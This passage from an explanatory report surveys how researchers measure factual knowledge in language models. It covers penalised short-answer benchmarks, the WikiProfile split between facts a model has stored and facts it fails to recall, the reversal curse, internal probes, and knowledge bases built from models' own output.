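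The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026. It leaves out questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so scores on v1.1 are not comparable with those on the first version. The company now calls the index the *net score*. On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on v1.1, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%.

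The two rankings differ because Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1 but made far fewer errors. Claude Fable 5.1's published accuracy and net score imply that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's published hallucination rate of 11% implies that it got about 59% right and only about 5% wrong. If the penalty for each error were less than about half a point, instead of one point, Claude Fable 5.1 would rank above Carbon. A user for whom errors do little harm might therefore reasonably prefer Claude Fable 5.1, despite its lower net score.

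Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, the average net scores on the public and private parts of v1.1 differed by only 0.2 points, so there is little sign that contamination has raised the public scores.

Short-answer tests that penalise wrong answers have also become more common relative to multiple-choice tests. Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro and added AA-Omniscience when it revised the composite index it uses to rank models, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks to Harder Business Tests*.

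### Questions and grades from models

An automated system wrote the questions for AA-Omniscience from textbooks, official documentation and similar sources. This makes it easy to add topics and replace old questions, but the system has to revise or remove questions that make sense only to someone looking at the source. It revised "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case from 2020, and it removed a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation.

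Such checks may miss ambiguities only a specialist would spot. AI agents helped create IKP, and many of its questions were ambiguous or wrong, though AA-Omniscience draws on different sources and uses different filters. Questions written by people have other faults, as the 119 questions about Colombian municipalities show.

Graders are mostly reliable on short, direct answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses to SimpleQA and disagreed with only two grades. But current models often write longer replies, which are harder to grade. To find the difficult cases, *SimpleQA Verified* ran the original grader ten times on each response and examined those whose grades varied most. These included replies that gave an approximate number, corrected an assumption in the question or claimed that the information was hard to find.

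Some of the trouble came from the grader's instructions, which required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure but included an example that accepted 1.75 metres for a height of 1.73. *SimpleQA Verified* instead gives an acceptable range for each number. For the number of UN Volunteers in 2019, the answer key gives 8,282 and accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365, including 8,333, which the original grader had marked wrong.

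The new instructions also treat hedging differently. If a model names two possible answers without choosing between them, the original grader counts the response as incorrect, and the new one counts it as not attempted. The change does not affect accuracy, but a model that often hedges could gain many points on a test that deducts points for errors.

### When a refusal hides knowledge

A model that says "I don't know" may still be able to produce the right answer. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to make its best guess on SimpleQA, the share of questions it declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. Roughly 9% of the additional answers were correct, so most of its refusals had been justified, but by declining it had missed more than a quarter of the questions it could answer correctly. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy also rose, from 37% to 46%.

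Epoch AI, a research institute, runs *SimpleQA Verified* on new models. When it asked the questions without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Differences in their accuracy would therefore have partly reflected how cautious they were.

In August 2026 Epoch began adding an instruction to every *SimpleQA Verified* question, telling the model that the test is a guessing game without penalties and that it should give its single best guess. Epoch chose the wording after trying nine instructions on 12 models. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to below 1%. Epoch withdrew its older scores, and published results for the benchmark now come from at least two procedures.

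Epoch's instruction encourages guessing and Artificial Analysis penalises it, because the two organisations want to measure different things. A researcher who wants to know how many facts a model can produce loses an observation with every refusal, and can accept a few lucky guesses to avoid that. Lucky guesses are rarer than on a multiple-choice exam, although a model can still sometimes guess a year or a nationality correctly. For a user who wants to know whether to believe an answer, refusals are part of the result, and removing them hides the difference between a model that declines when unsure and one that guesses. Testers could measure both by asking the same questions twice, once with an instruction to guess and once with a stated penalty for errors.

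## Telling facts a model lacks from facts it cannot recall

Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club in Manchester. If a model names another band when asked who played their first gig there, it may never have stored the fact. It may also have stored the fact but failed to recall it for this particular question, perhaps because its training text usually named the band before the club. Or it may have sampled a wrong answer by chance. A short-answer test counts all of these as the same error, but they need different remedies. Fixing a missing fact takes more training text or a larger model, while a model that has stored the fact may only need a better prompt or some thinking before it answers.

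Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it cannot recall. It relies only on a model's answers, so it also works for closed models.

### Ten questions about each fact

WikiProfile has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the facts, wrote ten questions about each, and checked with Google Search that each question had only one answer. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

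| Task | What the model receives | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The Wikipedia passage up to "along with bassist" | Encoding |
| Question in context | The same passage, then a question about the bassist's name | Encoding |
| Direct question, in two wordings | A question about who formed Love and Money with the three musicians | Knowledge |
| Reverse question, in two wordings | A question about which band Paterson formed with them | Knowledge |
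| Multiple-choice version of each of the four questions above | The question and four options, such as Love and Money and Deacon Blue | Recognition |

A direct question asks for the name that comes later in the passage, and a reverse question asks for the one that comes first.

Each model answers every question eight times, and it passes if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding tasks, and as known if it passes all four direct and reverse questions. The researchers test encoding without thinking, and knowledge both with and without it. Each fact then gets one of five profiles:

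- *direct recall*: encoded, and known without thinking;
- *recall with thinking*: encoded, but known only with thinking;
- *recall failure*: encoded, but not known even with thinking;
- *encoding failure*: neither encoded nor known;
- *inference without encoding*: not encoded, but known with thinking, perhaps because the model worked out the answer or because the encoding tasks missed the fact.

Suppose a passage names Maud Tessler as the designer of the Orrin Lighthouse (both invented), and a model gives these numbers of correct answers.

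| Correct answers out of eight | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | 3 | – |
| Question in context | 7 | – |
| "Who designed the Orrin Lighthouse?" | 7 | 8 |
| The same question in other words | 6 | 8 |
| "Which lighthouse did Maud Tessler design?" | 2 | 6 |
| The same question in other words | 1 | 5 |

The model passes the question in context, so the fact is encoded. It fails both reverse questions without thinking but passes all four with thinking, so the profile is recall with thinking. With one fewer correct answer in the last row, the model would score exactly half, which is not enough to pass, and the profile would be recall failure.

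### Nearly everything encoded, much of it not recalled

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, the newest of which date from late 2025. The table shows seven of them.

| Share of facts, in % | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
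| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With thinking, the models recalled more than half of these. Of the facts that Gemini 3 Pro still did not know, 87% were recall failures, whereas for Gemma 3 4B two thirds were encoding failures.

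Encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest Gemma model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more facts but do not necessarily recall them better. However, recall failures rose partly because the largest model had encoded more facts, and only an encoded fact can count as a recall failure. Gemma 3 1B directly recalled 6% of the facts it had encoded and Gemma 3 27B directly recalled 47%, so recall also improved greatly with size.

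Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. They infer that models' weakness on obscure subjects, which PopQA had measured, is now mainly a problem of recall.

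The gap between rare and popular facts is larger for recall in percentage points, but so few facts are missing from the model that the gap in encoding can only be small. Popularity matters more for encoding when the failure rates are compared as ratios. Gemini 3 Pro was eleven times as likely to lack a rare fact as a popular one (5.5% against 0.5%), but only 2.4 times as likely to fail to recall it (36.7% against 15.4%).

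### How much of the gap comes from the method

The rules themselves produce a gap between encoding and knowledge, because passing at least one of two tasks is easier than passing all of four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks for 99% of facts, but all four knowledge questions for only 66%. Real results on the same fact are not independent, which makes the effect smaller, but the strongest models' figures are close to these.

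By the four-question rule, GPT-5 without thinking failed to recall 35% of the facts it had encoded. The figure would be 17% if only the two direct questions counted. About half of its recall failures are therefore facts that it could produce when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia passage, but not when the question reversed that order.

The encoding tasks may also be too easy. The passages have a median length of 100 words, and a model might guess the missing name from the context. Gemini 2.5 Pro was instructed to reject obvious cases, such as a passage that mentions Johannesburg just before the words "South Africa", but this filtering relies on one model's judgement. Gemma 3 1B passed an encoding task for only 14% of the facts, so guessing is at least hard for a small model. A larger model can draw on more background knowledge. Testing it on passages about events after its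 training would show how often it guesses correctly.

A partly stored fact can produce the same result as a guess. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) distinguishes errors on facts a model has not stored from errors on facts it has stored too imprecisely to recall. If a model has narrowed a founding year down to ten candidates, the details in a Wikipedia passage might let it pick the right one. WikiProfile would then classify the fact as encoded but not recalled, even though the model had stored only part of it.

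Calderon and colleagues checked several other choices:

- They tried stricter and looser pass marks. Even when a model had to get at least 99% of its gradable answers right, the strongest models had still encoded nearly all the facts, and they still needed thinking for more than 10%. This makes lucky guesses a less likely explanation, though a model can also guess the same name every time.
- GPT-5 regraded 4,160 responses and agreed with the original grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 98.2%.
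- With eight answers per question, sampling changed a model's overall results by only about half a point in either direction.
- None of 104 statistical comparisons found a significant difference in the average pass rate between the two wordings of a question.
- People reviewed 237 facts on which the strongest models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 of them as faulty.

None of these checks applies the same rule to encoding and knowledge, such as requiring a model to pass both of two tasks for each. There is good evidence that models fail to recall some facts they have stored, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how encoding and knowledge are defined.

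Wikipedia is also a favourable test case, because developers usually include it in their training text. The researchers chose it partly for this reason and do not claim that the results extend to other sources. By contrast, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new model, found that more than 60% of the web pages relevant to a set of short factual questions were missing from the model's training text. The developers had either not selected these pages or filtered them out. Other pages may have stated some of the same facts, but missing knowledge could still be the main problem for questions like these.

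### The reversal curse

Reverse questions have been known to be difficult since 2023, when Berglund, Tong and colleagues, in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on sentences about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When the question followed the order of the training sentence, as in "Who composed 'Abyssal Melodies'?", GPT-3 was right 96.7% of the time. When it was given the name and had to produce the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. After training on a second group of sentences, which put the name first, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one when it received the description. GPT-3 had apparently learned no link from the description to the name.

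The effect also seems to occur with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given these parents' names, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposes one remedy, which is to train models on each text a second time with its word order reversed and its names left intact.

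In WikiProfile the difference is much smaller. When answering without a thinking step, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

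Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, point to another explanation. With "Love and Money" among the options, a model can start from the band, recall that its bassist was Bobby Paterson, and match him to the question, so it needs only the forward link. Lin and colleagues trained models on sentences like those in the 2023 study and asked them questions with and without options. The table shows how Llama 3 8B did when it had to name the person who fitted a description.

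| Order of the training sentences | Score without options, in % | Accuracy with four options, in % |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Description, then name | 86.1 | 31.4 |

After training on sentences that began with the description, the model could usually produce the right name, but when asked to choose from four names it did little better than the 25% expected by chance. The options may not have helped because the model starts from each name and tries to recall the description, the reverse of the order in its training sentences. When the researchers had other models write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models usually began with a name.

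WikiProfile's multiple-choice results are therefore compatible with a model storing a link in only one direction. If it does, failing the reverse question is not clearly a sign of either a missing fact or a failure of recall. Lu and colleagues' storage experiments also suggest that ordinarily trained models store the two directions separately.

### Hidden knowledge inside the network

A model's internal states might reveal a fact that it has stored but does not produce. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues looked for such *hidden knowledge* with K, their measure of how often a correct answer scores above an incorrect one. They define a model as having hidden knowledge of a set of facts if a classifier that reads its internal states has a significantly higher average K than every score based on its output.

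The researchers used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B each generated 1,000 answers to every question, and the researchers added the correct answer if it was not among them. They trained the classifier on answers to other questions, mostly ones the model could answer. The output scores included the probability of the answer and P(True), the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

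One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW has an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
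| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs, and only the classifier ranked the correct answer higher in all eight. Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in its 1,000 attempts.

On average, the classifier's K was 40% higher than that of the best output score, with a difference of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) consistently did better than the answer's own probability, so the models were better at checking answers than at producing them. Using the classifier to choose the highest-scoring of the 1,000 answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, so much of the possible gain was missed because, for some questions, the models never generated the right answer.

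A trained classifier can also learn patterns from its training questions that help it answer, as optimised prompts did on LAMA. For example, many products carry their maker's name, and a classifier that had learned this could rank both Volvo answers first without any stored fact about the bus. The researchers kept the test facts out of the classifier's training, but it could still have learned general patterns like this one.

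Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that much of the knowledge that seems hidden inside a model can be read from its output scores. They asked a small Qwen 3 model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises, and it always answered "yes", which was right half the time. A classifier on the model's internal states scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, and comparing the output scores for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time. The information had reached the output, but the model always answered "yes" only because the score for "yes" was always higher. Shifting the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy to 81%.

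That explanation does not directly apply to *Inside-Out*, because K compares answers with each other and needs no cut-off. Villuri and colleagues also report a more relevant finding, that when models wrote free answers, ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as the internal states did. They note that earlier studies, including *Inside-Out*, lack this control.

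Ye and colleagues could verify that the material was in the training data of their model, OLMo 2. On rare facts, a classifier applied to the model's internal states scored 84%, while the model scored 54% on the multiple-choice questions. Chance is probably about 50% for the classifier and 25% for the model, so the 30-point gap does not measure how many facts the model stores but cannot recall. The gap was smaller in larger models, so results from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters may overstate it for the largest ones.

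### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Thinking helps models answer even questions that don't require several steps of reasoning, such as where Oasis first played. In models trained to think before answering, it recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they could not recall without thinking, but less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. It helped most where recall was weakest. For GPT-5, thinking narrowed the difference between direct and reverse questions from nine points to two.

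Calderon and colleagues infer that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have already stored. More varied answers could also produce an occasional success, but these models became more consistently right across their eight attempts. The larger versions of Gemma 3, which the researchers only prompted to reason step by step, instead got more questions right at least once but fewer right nearly every time. The comparison with facts the models had not stored is weaker evidence, because a model that lacks a fact has probably also stored less about the subject and so has less to reason from.

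In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, using *SimpleQA Verified* and 1,000 simple questions made from Wikidata triples. With up to 100 answers per question, all three models answered more questions correctly at least once when thinking was on. Thinking did not clearly help more on questions that required several steps than on simple ones.

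Part of the effect does not depend on what the model writes. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Its accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on *SimpleQA Verified*, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the Wikidata questions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length matters. Each extra token gives the network another round of computation before it answers. However, filler beyond about 2,000 tokens made the results on *SimpleQA Verified* worse.

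Real thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly reduced versions of the two question sets. For a single answer, filler therefore seems to provide most of the gain. Over many attempts, real thinking remained clearly better, so its content must also help.

To study the content, the researchers extracted the facts the model had recalled while thinking. They deleted any that restated the question or gave away its answer, then gave the model the rest with thinking off. This recovered most of the gain over many attempts and worked much better than filler of the same length. For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but it could when given a list of the other nine. The researchers call this *factual priming*. When they also removed every fact that mentioned the answer in any connection, the benefit shrank but did not disappear.

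Wrong facts recalled during thinking can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On *SimpleQA Verified*, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the thinking was correct, and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Most of this difference is probably because harder questions cause more errors in both the thinking and the answer. The difference was smaller, but still present, between attempts at the same question. Keeping only the attempts with correct facts would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%, but identifying those attempts required web search.

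Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four models that already think before answering and found that, by default, they did not reason as well as they could when recalling facts. Telling them to think step by step improved their results on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, as did training that rewarded correct answers. With a different prompt or further training, the same models may therefore recall some of the facts that WikiProfile classifies as recall failures.

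## Asking models to state everything they know

Every exam, quiz and cloze test starts from facts that its designers chose. A benchmark built from Wikidata, for example, has no questions about people's hobbies, because Wikidata has no relation for them. When researchers had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, state facts without specifying which ones, it produced about 24,000 triples about hobbies and 84,000 about art styles. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem *availability bias*, a term from psychology for people's habit of judging by whatever comes to mind most easily. A model may know a great deal that no benchmark covers, and a high score may only show that it knows the subjects people like to ask about.

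The alternative is to let the model state facts of its own choosing and check them afterwards.

### GPTKB: from one subject to the next

Hu and colleagues built GPTKB in this way. They started with a single subject, Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who described a system of linked documents in 1945, and repeated three steps:

1. Ask the model for everything it knows about the subject, as triples. The prompt suggests 50 to 100 or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. It also tells the model to return an empty list if it doesn't know the subject.
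2. Ask the same model which objects in these triples are named entities, such as MIT or Everett, Bush's birthplace. In early attempts, the process had drifted into translations and facts about words.
3. Use each new entity as a subject in the next round.

Alan Turing appeared after two rounds and Kyoto after three. By the tenth round, GPT-4o mini had received 5.8 million names and returned 101 million triples about 2.9 million of them. The process took 27 hours and cost $3,500, including trial runs. A later version, *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), used the stronger GPT-4.1 and cost about $14,000 for 100 million triples.

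Such a collection can reveal things that nobody planned to test. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) reports spikes at 1753 and 1758 in a count of the years in version 1.5. GPT-4.1 had given those years as the dates when thousands of species were first described. Linnaeus published the works that founded the modern naming of plants and animals in those years.

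Only 16% of the statements about spouses had a counterpart in the other direction. When asked directly for 100 of the missing counterparts, GPT-4.1 gave the expected name only 9% of the time. Some of the original statements may have been wrong, but the result resembles the reversal curse and suggests that the model could not recall most of the missing counterparts, rather than having just left them out.

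### Why a larger knowledge base may contain less knowledge

Hu and colleagues stopped after ten rounds, so GPTKB's size doesn't show how much more the model could have stated. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) tested whether the process ends by itself on narrow topics. With GPT-4.1 mini and English prompts, it ended in all 30 standard runs, after an average of about 1,670 entities for ancient Babylon and 163 for the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*.

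In Italian, German and French, the runs on Babylon had not finished after 96 hours. The model kept producing variants of the same name, such as "government of Elam" and "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Llama 4 Scout had reached 440,000 entities when the researchers stopped the run, and most of its 2.5 million triples were invented. A model that generates false triples can therefore produce a much larger knowledge base than a model with more factual knowledge.

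Repeated runs also differ. Of all the entity names in two standard runs on Babylon, about a third appeared in both, although 58% had a close match in meaning. Agreement was higher for well-known entities.

### Three measurements of accuracy

To check GPTKB, Hu and colleagues searched the web for the subject and object of 1,000 triples. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged each triple from the top five search results. It rated 31% as true, 61% as plausible, 1% as implausible and 7% as false. The same method rated 75% of a sample from version 1.5 as true.

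Some of the remaining errors did not come from GPT-4.1. Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 triples from version 1.5 that they could not confirm. The object was wrong in 32, and the subject was obscure, ambiguous or non-existent in nine. The relation made little sense in the other nine, probably because a program had merged relations with similar names.

Names can also be ambiguous. "Munich" can mean the city or a 2005 film, and the earlier versions mostly identified entities by name alone. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) gives each entity its own identifier and a short description. Human checkers found 94.5% of a sample of 200 of its 38.4 million triples to be true. An automatic judge rated 92.8% of a larger sample as true, but only 80.0% when it could not see the subject's description and so could not always tell which entity a triple was about. The rise from 31% to 94.5% across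 the three versions reflects changes in how the knowledge base was built and checked, as well as in the models' knowledge.

### LLMPEDIA: an encyclopedia from memory

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, applied the same idea to whole articles. A model writes an encyclopedia article without looking anything up, and the links that pass several filters become the subjects of new articles. Starting from an article on Vannevar Bush, GPT-5 mini wrote about a million articles, while a DeepSeek V3 model and Llama 3.3 70B wrote about 120,000 each. Shorter runs on particular topics brought the total to about 1.3 million. When the researchers compared 120,000 articles from each model, only 7.3% of all the subjects appeared in all three sets.

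Checking every article would have cost too much, so they checked 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects. An earlier paper on the method, *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), describes the procedure:

- GPT-4.1 nano extracts up to ten claims from an article.
- A program looks for evidence using only the subject's name, so that the article's wording cannot influence the search. The evidence is either the subject's Wikipedia article or up to three pages from 133 approved websites.
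- GPT-4.1 nano labels each claim as supported, refuted or unsettled by the evidence.

A human annotator reviewed 99 of the Wikipedia-based labels and agreed with about nine in ten of the "supported" and "unsettled" ones. The annotator considered 24 claims refuted, while GPT-4.1 nano labeled 33 as refuted.

The main result comes from 1,000 randomly chosen articles written by GPT-5 mini. Wikipedia had an article on 567 of the subjects, and it supported 68.4% of the claims about those subjects. The table also shows how the results changed with the number of links between a subject and Vannevar Bush.

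| GPT-5 mini, checked against Wikipedia | Subjects on Wikipedia, in % | Supported, in % | Refuted, in % | Unsettled, in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link away | 100 | 94.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Three links away | 84 | 80.3 | 0.6 | 19.1 |
| Six links away | 51 | 56.0 | 1.0 | 43.0 |
| Random sample | 56.7 | 68.4 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

### Rare knowledge or invention

Suppose a model writes that a little-known chemist went to school in Leeds, and Wikipedia's article on the chemist does not mention a school. The article does not show whether the model recalled an obscure fact or made the claim up.

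Some unsettled claims are true. Wikipedia supported four of ten claims about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and left the other six unsettled, but other web pages supported five of those six. Other unsettled claims are invented, since the process can produce articles about subjects that don't exist.

In their first paper, Saeed and Razniewski argue that GPT-5 mini does not state more falsehoods about obscure subjects, because the share of refuted claims stays at or below 2%. That doesn't follow, because a short Wikipedia article seldom contradicts an invented detail. In their later paper, they acknowledge that the evidence cannot distinguish rare knowledge from plausible invention. If the labels are right, the share of true claims in the random sample could be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

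Both papers also point out that 68.4% is more than 21 points below leading models' scores on MMLU, which is nearly saturated. But the two figures measure different things. Every MMLU question has an answer in the key, so no answer can be unsettled. An MMLU score is also a share of the questions asked, whereas 68.4% is a share of the claims the model chose to make, so a more cautious model could get a higher figure without knowing more.

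The result also depends heavily on the subjects. When they came from the 1,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles, 86.0% of LLMPEDIA's claims were supported. Leaving out unsettled claims would raise the figure for the random sample to 97.1%, above most MMLU scores, so it doesn't solve the problem. Ghosh and colleagues compare GPTKB v1.5's 75% with GPT-4.1's 90.2% on MMLU, and that comparison has similar weaknesses.

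### BeQu: counting what a model leaves out

GPTKB and LLMPEDIA measure how many of a model's statements are true, but not how many facts it omits. Giordano and Razniewski designed BeQu, the benchmark in *Beyond Questions*, to measure both. They drew its 10,000 subjects at random from Wikipedia and filtered them for length and clarity. For each subject, they collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web pages, then used a language model to extract reference triples from these pages.

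The tested model receives GPTKB's prompt. A grader model then calculates two measures:

- *precision*, the share of the tested model's triples that the collected texts support;
- *recall*, the share of the reference triples that follow from the tested model's triples.

F1 combines the two, as in KAMEL. To limit the cost, the researchers tested 20 models on 500 of the subjects and graded a sample of the triples. The table shows seven of the models.

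| BeQu, in % | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.1 | 26.4 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9 | 25.0 | 37.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3 | 34.9 | 37.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 24.5 | 34.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 82.7 | 8.9 | 16.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.5 | 6.7 | 11.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.7 | 5.6 | 8.6 |

The differences between the top three are not statistically significant, but Gemini 3 Flash covered more facts than the other two and was right less often.

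No model's recall exceeded 35%, but this figure is not the share of facts that a model knows. The prompt suggests as few as five triples for an obscure subject, while the reference includes all the facts found in about 20 web pages. The reference is also incomplete. In a test on 100 subjects, 20 web pages contained only 41% of the information in 200 pages, so collecting more pages would probably lower every model's recall.

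Larger models generally did better. Among the ten models with published sizes, F1 correlated at 0.85 with the logarithm of the parameter count. Llama 4 Scout was an exception, as it was on IKP, and scored below the much smaller Gemma 3 12B.

More thinking raised Claude Opus 4.6's F1 from 27.7% to 39.1%. Its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, even though its precision fell from 70.8% to 54.2%. With little thinking, it returned nothing for 90 of the 500 subjects, compared with 15 at the highest setting, so the gain may come from answering more often rather than from recalling facts better. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the amount of thinking changed F1 by less than three points.

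**Prompt format.** Restricting GPT-5.4 to a fixed list of relations raised its precision from 54.9% to 77.3% but lowered its recall from 24.6% to 11.7%. Prompt wording mattered most for Llama 4 Scout, whose F1 rose from 11.2% with GPTKB's prompt to 19.1% with one from an earlier project, so its low rank is partly due to the standard prompt.

Giordano and Razniewski also made up 100 subjects, such as the Valdora Strait, for which the right response is an empty list. GPT-5.4 stated facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

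### ListQA: questions with several correct answers

Omissions are easier to measure when the complete answer is a short list. For this reason, *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) returns to fixed questions, but each of its 9,045 questions has between three and ten correct answers. Human annotators took the questions from Wikipedia tables and limited many of them to a specific period so that the answers would not change. The questions resemble the many-to-many relations that caused problems in cloze tests.

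One question asks which films won the Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film between 2017 and 2022. The answer key lists *Vaselinetjie*, *Kanarie*, *Poppie Nongena* and *Gaia*. A model answered with *Wonderlus*, *Gaia*, *Poppie Nongena* and *Vaselinetjie*. A program pairs each item in the model's list with the most similar unused item in the key, and a grader model judges each pair. Three pairs are correct, which gives

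correctness (precision) = 3 correct / 4 items in the model's list = 75%

completeness (recall) = 3 correct / 4 items in the key = 75%

F1 is also 75%. If the model had left out *Wonderlus*, correctness would have been 100%, completeness would have stayed at 75%, and F1 would have been 86%.

Among models run without thinking, GPT-5.4 had the best F1, 36.5%. It scored 44.5% on simple lists and 24.9% on questions that also asked for details of each item, such as who received an award nomination and whether they won. Thinking improved the results of every model tested with it.

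Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave some of the models the Wikipedia page each question was based on, to test whether they lacked the facts or only struggled to assemble a list. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 34.6% to 84.7%, and Gemma 4 31B's from 16.0% to 80.5%. Most of the errors therefore came from facts the models didn't know or didn't recall.

A check of 481 questions found errors in only 1.7%. But each answer key comes from a single table, and the researchers did not check other sources for missing items. If the table is incomplete, a model loses points for a correct answer. The questions are also heavily biased toward the United States, which 78% of them concern.

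### Omissions and the cost of checking

A researcher can test whether a model has stored someone's birthplace by asking for it, but when the request is open, the model's training affects which facts it includes. On BeQu, GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, but for at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training made it less likely to describe people.

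In an earlier test on 200 subjects, F1 rose from 23.2% for GPT-5 to 45.3% for GPT-5.1, fell to 28.4% for GPT-5.2, and later reached 50.7% for GPT-5.5. Most of the variation came from recall. OpenAI's models are unlikely to have gained and lost that much knowledge from one release to the next, so the scores probably reflect how much of its knowledge each model stated.

Checking free statements is also slower and less reliable than comparing a multiple-choice letter with an answer key. BeQu's grader agreed with a human on 83% of 200 decisions. In one case, a model said Derozio Memorial College was in Rajarhat, and the grader did not count the statement as supported because the passages it received mentioned only Kolkata, the city Rajarhat is part of.

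In their first paper, Saeed and Razniewski suggest combining open requests with direct questions about the same subjects. If a model left a fact out of its article but gave it when asked, researchers would know that the omission was not due to a lack of knowledge.
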